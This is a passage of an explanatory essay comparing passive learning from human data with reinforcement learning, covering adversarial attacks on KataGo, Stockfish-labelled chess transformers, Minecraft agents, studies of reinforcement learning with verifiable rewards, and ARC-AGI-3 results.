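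The solution was to use human data again. The Diplomacy program Diplodocus trains by self-play, but with a method that keeps its play close to how people play. Its developers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament that included expert players, and they describe the resulting agent as strong and able to perform well with people. The human games served a different purpose here than in AlphaStar. Diplodocus learned from them which conventions its partners followed, and it couldn't have learned this from any number of games against itself.

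### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go meets all of these conditions, and in theory self-play should approach a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this by training programs, which they call adversaries, with the sole aim of beating KataGo. An adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and can use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. People who use a different scoring rule might not count these as real defeats, and simply banning early passes stopped the attack.

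Training the second adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any person. Even with 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

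The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who in turn have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. So a rock-paper-scissors cycle can appear even at a superhuman level. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

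KataGo's developers then began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** A new adversary with the same basic trick beat a KataGo version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used a different trick against a slightly older version and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. In this trick, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.
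- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against. A new one, trained with less than 5% of its compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- **A different type of neural network.** This also lost to the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way may rarely explore unusual positions. If neither copy ever builds such a ring, their games don't show how to defend one. Offline learners have similar gaps in their data. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples of the attack. It seems to have learned only about the particular rings it had seen, while people need just a short explanation to defend against every version of the attack.

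Human game records would probably not have filled the gap either. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses. The learner that did exploit them also generated its own games, but it was trained to beat KataGo rather than to play well.

### A passive learner that plays chess without search

A passive learner can also become very good at a game if its labels are good enough. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on chess positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. The networks never played a game during training. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the probability of winning after every legal move, and the networks learned to predict these estimates.

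A network can play by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without looking ahead. The largest networks reached grandmaster level against people and solved difficult chess puzzles. They also did well on positions that weren't in the training data, so they can't just have memorised the answers.

The positions came from people, but the labels came from Stockfish, a program that searches through millions of possible continuations. The network learned to approximate results that Stockfish had calculated in advance, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search algorithm into a network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used the same approach, with labels from Stockfish 17.

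Stockfish's labels also covered moves that nobody had played. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and a record of a human game shows the consequences of only one. The passive Atari networks in the previous section did much better when they could copy estimates for every action, and the chess networks had similar estimates from the start.

This suggests that the human-trained Go network fell behind AlphaGo Zero at least partly because of its labels, not because it was passive. A developer with a strong program to label every move could train a good player from human positions alone. A new game, though, would have no such program and no human records, and AlphaZero needs neither.

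## How passive pretraining on text overtook learning by acting

A network trained on Stockfish's labels can play chess at grandmaster level but can't do anything else. Language models also learned without acting, by predicting text that people had written, and they acquired far more general abilities. Many researchers had expected for years that general ability would come from agents in simulated worlds.

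By then, reinforcement learning had produced programs that matched or beat people at Go, poker, StarCraft II and many Atari games, but each program could do only one thing. According to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), DeepMind had hoped its Atari agent would use what it learned in one game to help with others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

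From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold but changed the method little. People have written about nearly everything, so a model that learns to predict their text picks up some Greek philosophy, particle physics and fashion advice. According to Ord, developers discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only when the public tried the models. Even Silver and Sutton, who want a return to learning from experience, write that researchers largely gave it up because models trained on human data were so much more general.

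### Barak's argument

Boaz Barak's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* offers an explanation, which he developed further in a reply to Gwern's essay. His argument has four steps:

1. More computation produces more intelligence.
2. Training a model to predict fixed data is the best known way to turn large amounts of computation into intelligence.
3. Developers therefore spend nearly all of their compute on prediction. Barak put the share at 99.9% for GPT-3.5.
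4. Most of the intelligence of an agent built on such a model therefore comes from the predictor, which isn't an agent.

Barak compares the predictor to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but would let him lift as much as a champion weightlifter. In the same way, a predictor can add intelligence to the person or other AI using it. He accepts that agents are useful and that developers can make one from a predictor by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or just a suitable prompt. He disagrees with Gwern mainly about where an agent's intelligence comes from.

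More computation doesn't help if the task is too narrow. Another billion games of Go would not have taught AlphaZero to write. Predicting text is a broader task because any problem that someone can pose and answer in writing can be treated as text to continue.

The last step is the weakest, because a share of the compute isn't the same as a share of the ability. A 17-year-old who takes 45 hours of driving lessons has already been awake for about 100,000 hours, so the lessons make up less than 0.1% of her experience. She could already judge distances and read signs, but she couldn't drive without the lessons.

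### Why prediction can use so much compute

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a model trains on an article of 1,000 tokens, it predicts the 500th from the 499 that the writer wrote, not from its own guesses. The whole article exists in advance, so chips can compute all 1,000 predictions at the same time.

A model that learns by solving problems has to write its answer one token at a time, and it gets feedback on a 1,000-token answer only after finishing it. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, as they did with AlphaZero's games, but this doesn't make any single attempt shorter.

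The wait for a reward is much longer when the outcome depends on the outside world. Barak argues that nobody could take 3.6 trillion training steps by having a model act and wait for a reward each time. If each reward took an hour, a million copies acting at once would need about 410 years. The wait almost disappears in a fast simulator, which is one reason self-play worked so well in board games.

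Prediction also shows the model where it went wrong. If the model writes a 1,000-token proof and a checker rejects it, the rejection alone doesn't reveal which step was wrong. A model that trains on someone else's correct proof gets a correction at every token it failed to predict.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures this difference in bits. An event that the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a token that the model gave a 25% probability carries 2 bits. A thousand such tokens carry 2,000 bits, whereas a win or a loss carries at most one bit on average, and 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate.

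Ord estimates how much information each token gives real models. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can also use the preceding text, the next token carries only about 3 bits.

For reinforcement learning, Ord uses the length of the reasoning a model writes before it gets a reward. DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason this way, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. He guesses that a model may write a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour or two.

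| Source of the signal | Tokens per signal | Bits per signal | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, late in pretraining | 1 | About 3 | About 3,000 |
| Right or wrong after a long chain of reasoning | 10,000 | At most 1 | At most 0.1 |
| Pass or fail on a long software task | 1,000,000 | At most 1 | At most 0.001 |

Pretraining therefore supplies about 30,000 times as many bits per token as reinforcement learning does on long reasoning problems, and about 3 million times as many as it does on the longest tasks. Giving partial credit would narrow the gap, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score.

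He also checks whether a model could hold this much information. By his figures, GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This comes to about 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate of the information in a token. But the match is weak evidence that the model kept this much, because it may not have filled every parameter to capacity. If it used only a tenth of the space, it would have kept about 0.3 bits per token.

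The more serious objection is that most of the bits in text may be useless for a given task. A printed list of coin tosses carries one bit per toss, but studying it doesn't improve any skill. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. By contrast, whether the model succeeded at its task is nearly always relevant to that task.

If one token in 20 comes from text about programming, and only 1% of the information in those tokens helps a model to program, pretraining supplies 3 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0015 useful bits per token. That is 2,000 times less than the raw 3 bits, but still 15 times the 0.0001 bits per token from a reward given after 10,000 tokens. Nobody knows the real proportions, and if the useful share were low enough, the reward would supply more.

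Some bits of information also matter more than others because they concern the learner's own mistakes. In Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiments, for example, the passive network did much better once its training data included some of its own games, even though those games supplied no more information per frame than the other network's games.

The one-bit limit applies only to learning from the reward. An agent can also learn to predict what it observes after each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate the results of possible actions. In tests of which training signals mattered, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and much less on learning to predict rewards. A learner that learns by prediction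 can therefore get a dense signal from its own actions as well as from a fixed dataset.

### The shift in compute since 2024

Barak wrote in 2023, when developers used reinforcement learning mostly to turn a pretrained text predictor into a polite chatbot. In another essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference*, Ord writes that this changed in late 2024, when the growth of pretraining had stalled and developers began to use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning.

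Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says it was still a small fraction of total training cost for o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. But according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, the improvements across those models, made over 18 months, came from training after pretraining.

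The clearest figures come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor took the pretrained model behind its first coding model and used 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining had. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning and the total only just exceeded that of pretraining, reinforcement learning's share of all training compute rose from about 5% to about half within a few months.

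For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share of additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. The other 15% went into Kimi K2.5, the pretrained model Cursor started from, which a Chinese company had released. But the 85% may include a good deal of passive learning. For Composer 2, which started from the same model, Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large collection of code.

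These are a company's own figures for models that specialise in programming, where automatic tests can easily supply rewards. Little public information exists about the split for the largest general models, and Epoch AI says data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited. Still, Barak's 99.9% is clearly out of date for some of the models used as agents.

A stage of training can also use most of the compute but supply little of the information. In reinforcement learning, a model uses much of its compute to write its attempts. By Ord's estimates, if it writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would have to process about 30,000 times as many tokens as in pretraining to receive the same number of bits. So although most of the compute used to train Composer 2.5 came after the original pretraining, nearly all the information may still have come from predicting text and code.

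Neither measure shows what a model could do without one part of its training. Researchers have come closer to testing this in the video game *Minecraft*.

### Three ways to find a diamond in Minecraft

*Minecraft* puts the player in a randomly generated landscape of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to chop wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

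OpenAI's VPT learned mainly from videos of people playing. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept the 70,000 suitable hours. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so they paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded every action. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified about 91% of keypresses correctly, and the researchers labeled the 70,000 hours with its predictions.

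VPT then learned to predict the players' actions through behaviour cloning. It could chop wood, but it built a table about once every five hours, while the paid players built more than five an hour. After further cloning on videos of the early game, it practised by reinforcement learning for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or about 200,000 hours of play. It then got a diamond in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people with the same goal.

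Both stages were necessary. The cloned policy never got a diamond without reinforcement learning, and an agent that started reinforcement learning with random parameters got almost no reward. Gathering a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a random agent that attacks half of the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. VPT didn't have to find this sequence by chance because it learned from videos of players who already knew how to gather logs.

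The effects of prediction and acting on VPT's skill depended on each other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of that skill came from each.

DreamerV3 used no human data and learned from 100 million steps of its own play, or about 1,400 hours. All ten of Hafner and colleagues' agents found at least one diamond, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The task was also easier than VPT's. An agent could craft an item with one action instead of dragging its parts around a menu, and it didn't have to hold down a key for as long to break a block. It also got a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond.

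Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced, never played the game during training. It used only the recordings of VPT's paid players, 2,541 hours in the version that Hafner and colleagues had. It trained in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. It learned to predict what a player would do when trying to get a particular item, and when the player would succeed.
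3. It practised inside its own model of the game, with rewards that the model also predicted, and changed its policy to get more of them.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares this recipe to the training of language models, which also learn from a large, varied dataset and then practise on their own output. Dreamer 4 learns passively, but its final stage uses on-policy data from an imagined game.

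Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, where it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%. The practice helped most with the hardest items. A cloned policy based on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

| System | Recorded human play | Its own play | Length of test episodes | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
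| VPT, cloning only | 70,000 hours of video, about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | None | 60 minutes | None |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same | About 200,000 hours | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | None | About 1,400 hours | Up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None in the real game | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 and DreamerV3 used similar amounts of play and had similar success. The comparison isn't exact, since Dreamer 4 had longer episodes and DreamerV3 had easier controls, but it doesn't suggest that an hour of the agent's own play is worth much more or less than an hour of recorded human play. The best result required far more of both kinds of data.

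Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 beat the cloned version of VPT with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video OpenAI collected, but VPT trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

A passive learner can also make good use of video without knowing most of the actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all 2,541 hours of video but the recorded actions for only 100 of them, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had them all. On two measures of image quality, it got 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. Baker and colleagues also found little gain from using more than 100 hours of recorded actions to label their videos.

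Practising in an imagined game works only while the model of the game is accurate, because a policy can't learn from imagined practice how the real game differs from the model. A person who played inside Dreamer 4's model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

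### How much text is left

The records of human Go games, the *Minecraft* videos and the text used for pretraining all contain the results of other people's exploration. Passive learning overtook learning by acting partly because this exploration was already recorded and developers could use it at almost no cost. Developers can't rely on such records for tasks that few people have done or written about.

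The supply of text is also finite. Silver and Sutton think it is nearly used up, but they give no figure for how much is left. Demand could grow quickly. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of data in roughly equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Repeating the millionfold increase in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would require 1,000 times as much text as that, which is over a million tokens, or about ten novels, from every person alive.

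Developers can stretch the supply by selecting better data or reusing the same data. VPT trained on its videos 30 times, and the versions from later in training did better after further cloning. Developers can also add other media. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a million hours of *Minecraft* video alone.

Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data alone is demonstrably slowing. Ord agrees that developers have made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 but soon withdrew the model. The slowdown may not be due to a shortage of text, however. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o to pretraining problems that the company has since fixed. And although Cursor uses reinforcement learning heavily, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI,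 using ten times as much total compute.

### The case for experience

Even an unlimited supply of human text would contain only what people know. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI that learned to reason from the texts of earlier periods. An AI that learned from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by the spirits in things, while one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one way of thinking to the next, people had to run experiments and change their minds when predictions failed.

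This is a good argument that somebody has to collect new observations, but human text could still contain undiscovered knowledge. Astronomers had published the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it. A passive learner might in principle find such an explanation if someone had recorded the evidence.

Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in training that relies on human ratings. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it can't reward a good idea he doesn't recognize. They want agents to learn from "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action, such as whether people enjoyed the cake. Agents would also learn continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Users would still set the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, the agent's reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

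Such rewards avoid the limits of human judgment, but they can take a long time to arrive. If an assistant recommends an exercise plan and the user's resting heart rate changes six weeks later, the assistant has received one number in six weeks, and the plan may not have caused the change. A million users would provide a million such numbers in the same time, but a language model gets more signals than that from a few thousand pages of text.

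Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could also learn a model of the world that predicts the consequences of their actions, much as DreamerV3 does. An agent would then predict the heart rate, sleep and steps recorded each day, so it would learn something before the final result came in. It could learn this model partly from human data, as Dreamer 4 did. Silver's company plans to use no human data, according to its investor Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, so its agents will have to discover for themselves even the long sequences of actions that people have already worked out.

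## Reinforcement learning after pretraining: new abilities or better use of old ones

Most developers pretrain a model on human-written text, then let it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. This practice makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only help the model find more reliably solutions that it already produced occasionally. If the second explanation is right, the range of problems a model can solve still comes mostly from passive pretraining.

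### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that an automatic check computes. For a maths problem, it can be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming problem, the check runs the model's code on a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used:

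1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to other questions.

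Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

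The model therefore needs questions that it sometimes gets right. The table shows how often a group contains at least one correct answer.

| Chance that a single answer is correct | At least one correct in 16 | At least one correct in 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

Without pretraining, the chance would be far lower than in the last row. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts, and it would get no reward on a maths problem until it solved the problem. By contrast, AlphaZero could start from random parameters because some games between random players end in a win, so it could learn from its first games.

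### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1 came earlier, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first widely documented model of this kind because DeepSeek published its method. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and trained it with reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations of how to reason. The model generated about 5.3 million answers during this training. With one attempt per problem, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

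The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, but the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step. Guo and colleagues left out demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

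R1-Zero also had defects, such as mixing English and Chinese in one answer. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with a few thousand demonstrations. Training on these alone brought the pretrained model to 59.0% on the AIME, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. So a few thousand examples produced most of the improvement, which is hard to explain unless pretraining had already supplied much of the ability. Guo and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute.

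### Giving the original model more attempts

If the ability was already there, the pretrained model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

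pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%.

Training can improve a model's success rate on a single attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 60%. The pretrained model overtakes the trained one at 18 attempts.

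Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
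| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose another 16 points on the problems it practised on but only 3 points on new ones, while its pass@256 on new problems kept falling. Early in training, pass@256 fell only a little, and one of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared raised it slightly on both sets of problems.

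On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the pretrained model solved 23 when it had many attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. On part of a programming test, the model solved one new problem after reinforcement learning but no longer solved four that it had solved before.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The pretrained model had found at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

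A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than the pretrained model it started from, even when both had many attempts at each problem. Passive learning from a stronger model thus extended what the smaller model could solve, which reinforcement learning had not done. But R1 had acquired some of its skill through reinforcement learning, so the smaller model benefited indirectly from R1's practice.

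Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning extended AlphaGo Zero's abilities but not those of these language models because a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves. Most answers that the pretrained model is unlikely to give are nonsense and earn no reward, so training mainly reinforces answers it already tended to give.

Even if that is right, the improvement on a single attempt is valuable. Someone who has no way of checking 256 answers can't use a model that gets only one of them right. Extra attempts help mainly when a program can pick out the correct answer, as when code comes with tests.

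### Solutions lost and found

Training can lose a rare solution because the model samples so few answers to each question. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing about that problem from those groups. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects such solutions, and most of its advantage came from not losing problems that the original model could already solve. The study recommends treating three operations separately: preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. It covers only one family of models and two mathematics tests.

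A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems.

Some of these apparent discoveries may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, so a few problems would look newly solvable even without training. Chance is less likely to explain the study's other result, that the model's pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's when the researchers restricted the updates to problems with no correct answer in a sample of eight.

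### Longer training, wider sampling and a first success

The experiments by Yue and colleagues ran for only a few hundred steps. ProRL, which trained a small model for much longer, reported that prolonged training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. *RLVE* (2025) started from a later ProRL model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained for more than 20,000 hours of chip time on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six tests by only 0.49 percentage points.

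*RLVE* then trained the same model in environments that adapt to it, and the average rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours. That is more than 20 times as much improvement per hour, so choosing suitable problems saved a lot of compute. The model had stalled on its old problems but could still learn more. But the higher average doesn't show whether it can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

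*BroRL* (2025) attributed the same plateau to too little exploration and got past it by sampling more answers to each problem. If a model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts on average, sampling 512 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of finding it from 1.6% to 40%, but the model has to write 32 times as many answers.

Developers can instead give the model its first success. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 solutions to a competition problem beyond its ability. The model then practised on the problem, generating 512 answers at a time, and learned to solve it. To check that it hadn't memorised the answer, the researchers wrote eight variants with different numbers. After 80 more steps of practice, the model solved these more than 80% of the time. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also starts with expert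 solutions, which it combines with the model's own reasoning before practice. The human recording in *Montezuma's Revenge* served the same purpose, since it led the agent to rewards it would rarely have found by itself.

### Where the improvement comes from

The broadest comparison so far gives little support to the idea that practice produces new abilities. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, with the models their developers had started from. The starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and Yang divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

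- **Finishing** is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the length limit.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often after finishing.
- **Reach** is the part that comes from problems the original model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the equivalent for the trained model.

Suppose a model finishes half of its answers within the limit and 80% of those are right, so its accuracy is 40%. If training teaches it to finish 90% of its answers and 80% of those are still right, its accuracy rises to 72%, although it reasons no better than before.

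With tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit made up 82% of the change. The original models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Where they had enough tokens to begin with, most of the improvement was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more sampling and a closer reading, only five still counted as new solutions. In most of the other cases, the original model also solved the problem when it had more attempts.

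Part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement may also have come from finishing more of its answers. Its accuracy and the length of its answers jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

Yang's results are less favourable to expert help than those in *CoScale-RL*. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying each problem's physical set-up. None clearly improved results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training run was small, and a description of the set-up is less help than 50 complete solutions.

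*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar on easier problems. After training, a small model solved 29 school maths problems it had previously got wrong, but the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study still concludes that longer training can add a modest amount of new reasoning.

Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the networks, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of internal activity that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and presents them as direct evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concludes that training changed the models' outputs without reshaping those representations.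 Both could be right, because the two studies measured different things.

### When better use becomes a new ability

Whether a solution was "already in" the original model depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit the number of attempts to what is practical. Similarly, AlphaZero's network could have played a perfect game of chess by luck when its parameters were still random, but that would not count as already having the ability.

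Better reliability on short problems can also make long tasks possible. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time. Most of the experiments above used problems the model answers in one go, so they would not detect this effect. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer interaction with an environment may be what current training lacks.

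### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well pretrained systems explore. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a system has to act to find out what its moves do and what it should aim for. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two earlier versions of the test as measuring "passive fluid intelligence".

When the test was released in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, according to a revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness carries forward only the notes that the model decides to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses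 long histories. An article on the news site EconoTimes still gave the same two figures on 28 October.

On 96% of levels, Astra with the second harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, so it did not succeed by trying moves at random until something worked. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans, much like the careful agent in the combination lock, which remembers the result of every press. However, the games are easier to learn than most real situations because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a fixed goal.

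The scores don't show which kind of training taught Astra to explore. OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and ARC Prize tested only the finished product. To separate the contributions, someone would have to test the pretrained model before reinforcement learning and again after different amounts of it. The harness also affects the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison for Astra's 62.7% is the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the same harness. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could do much better without further training by keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

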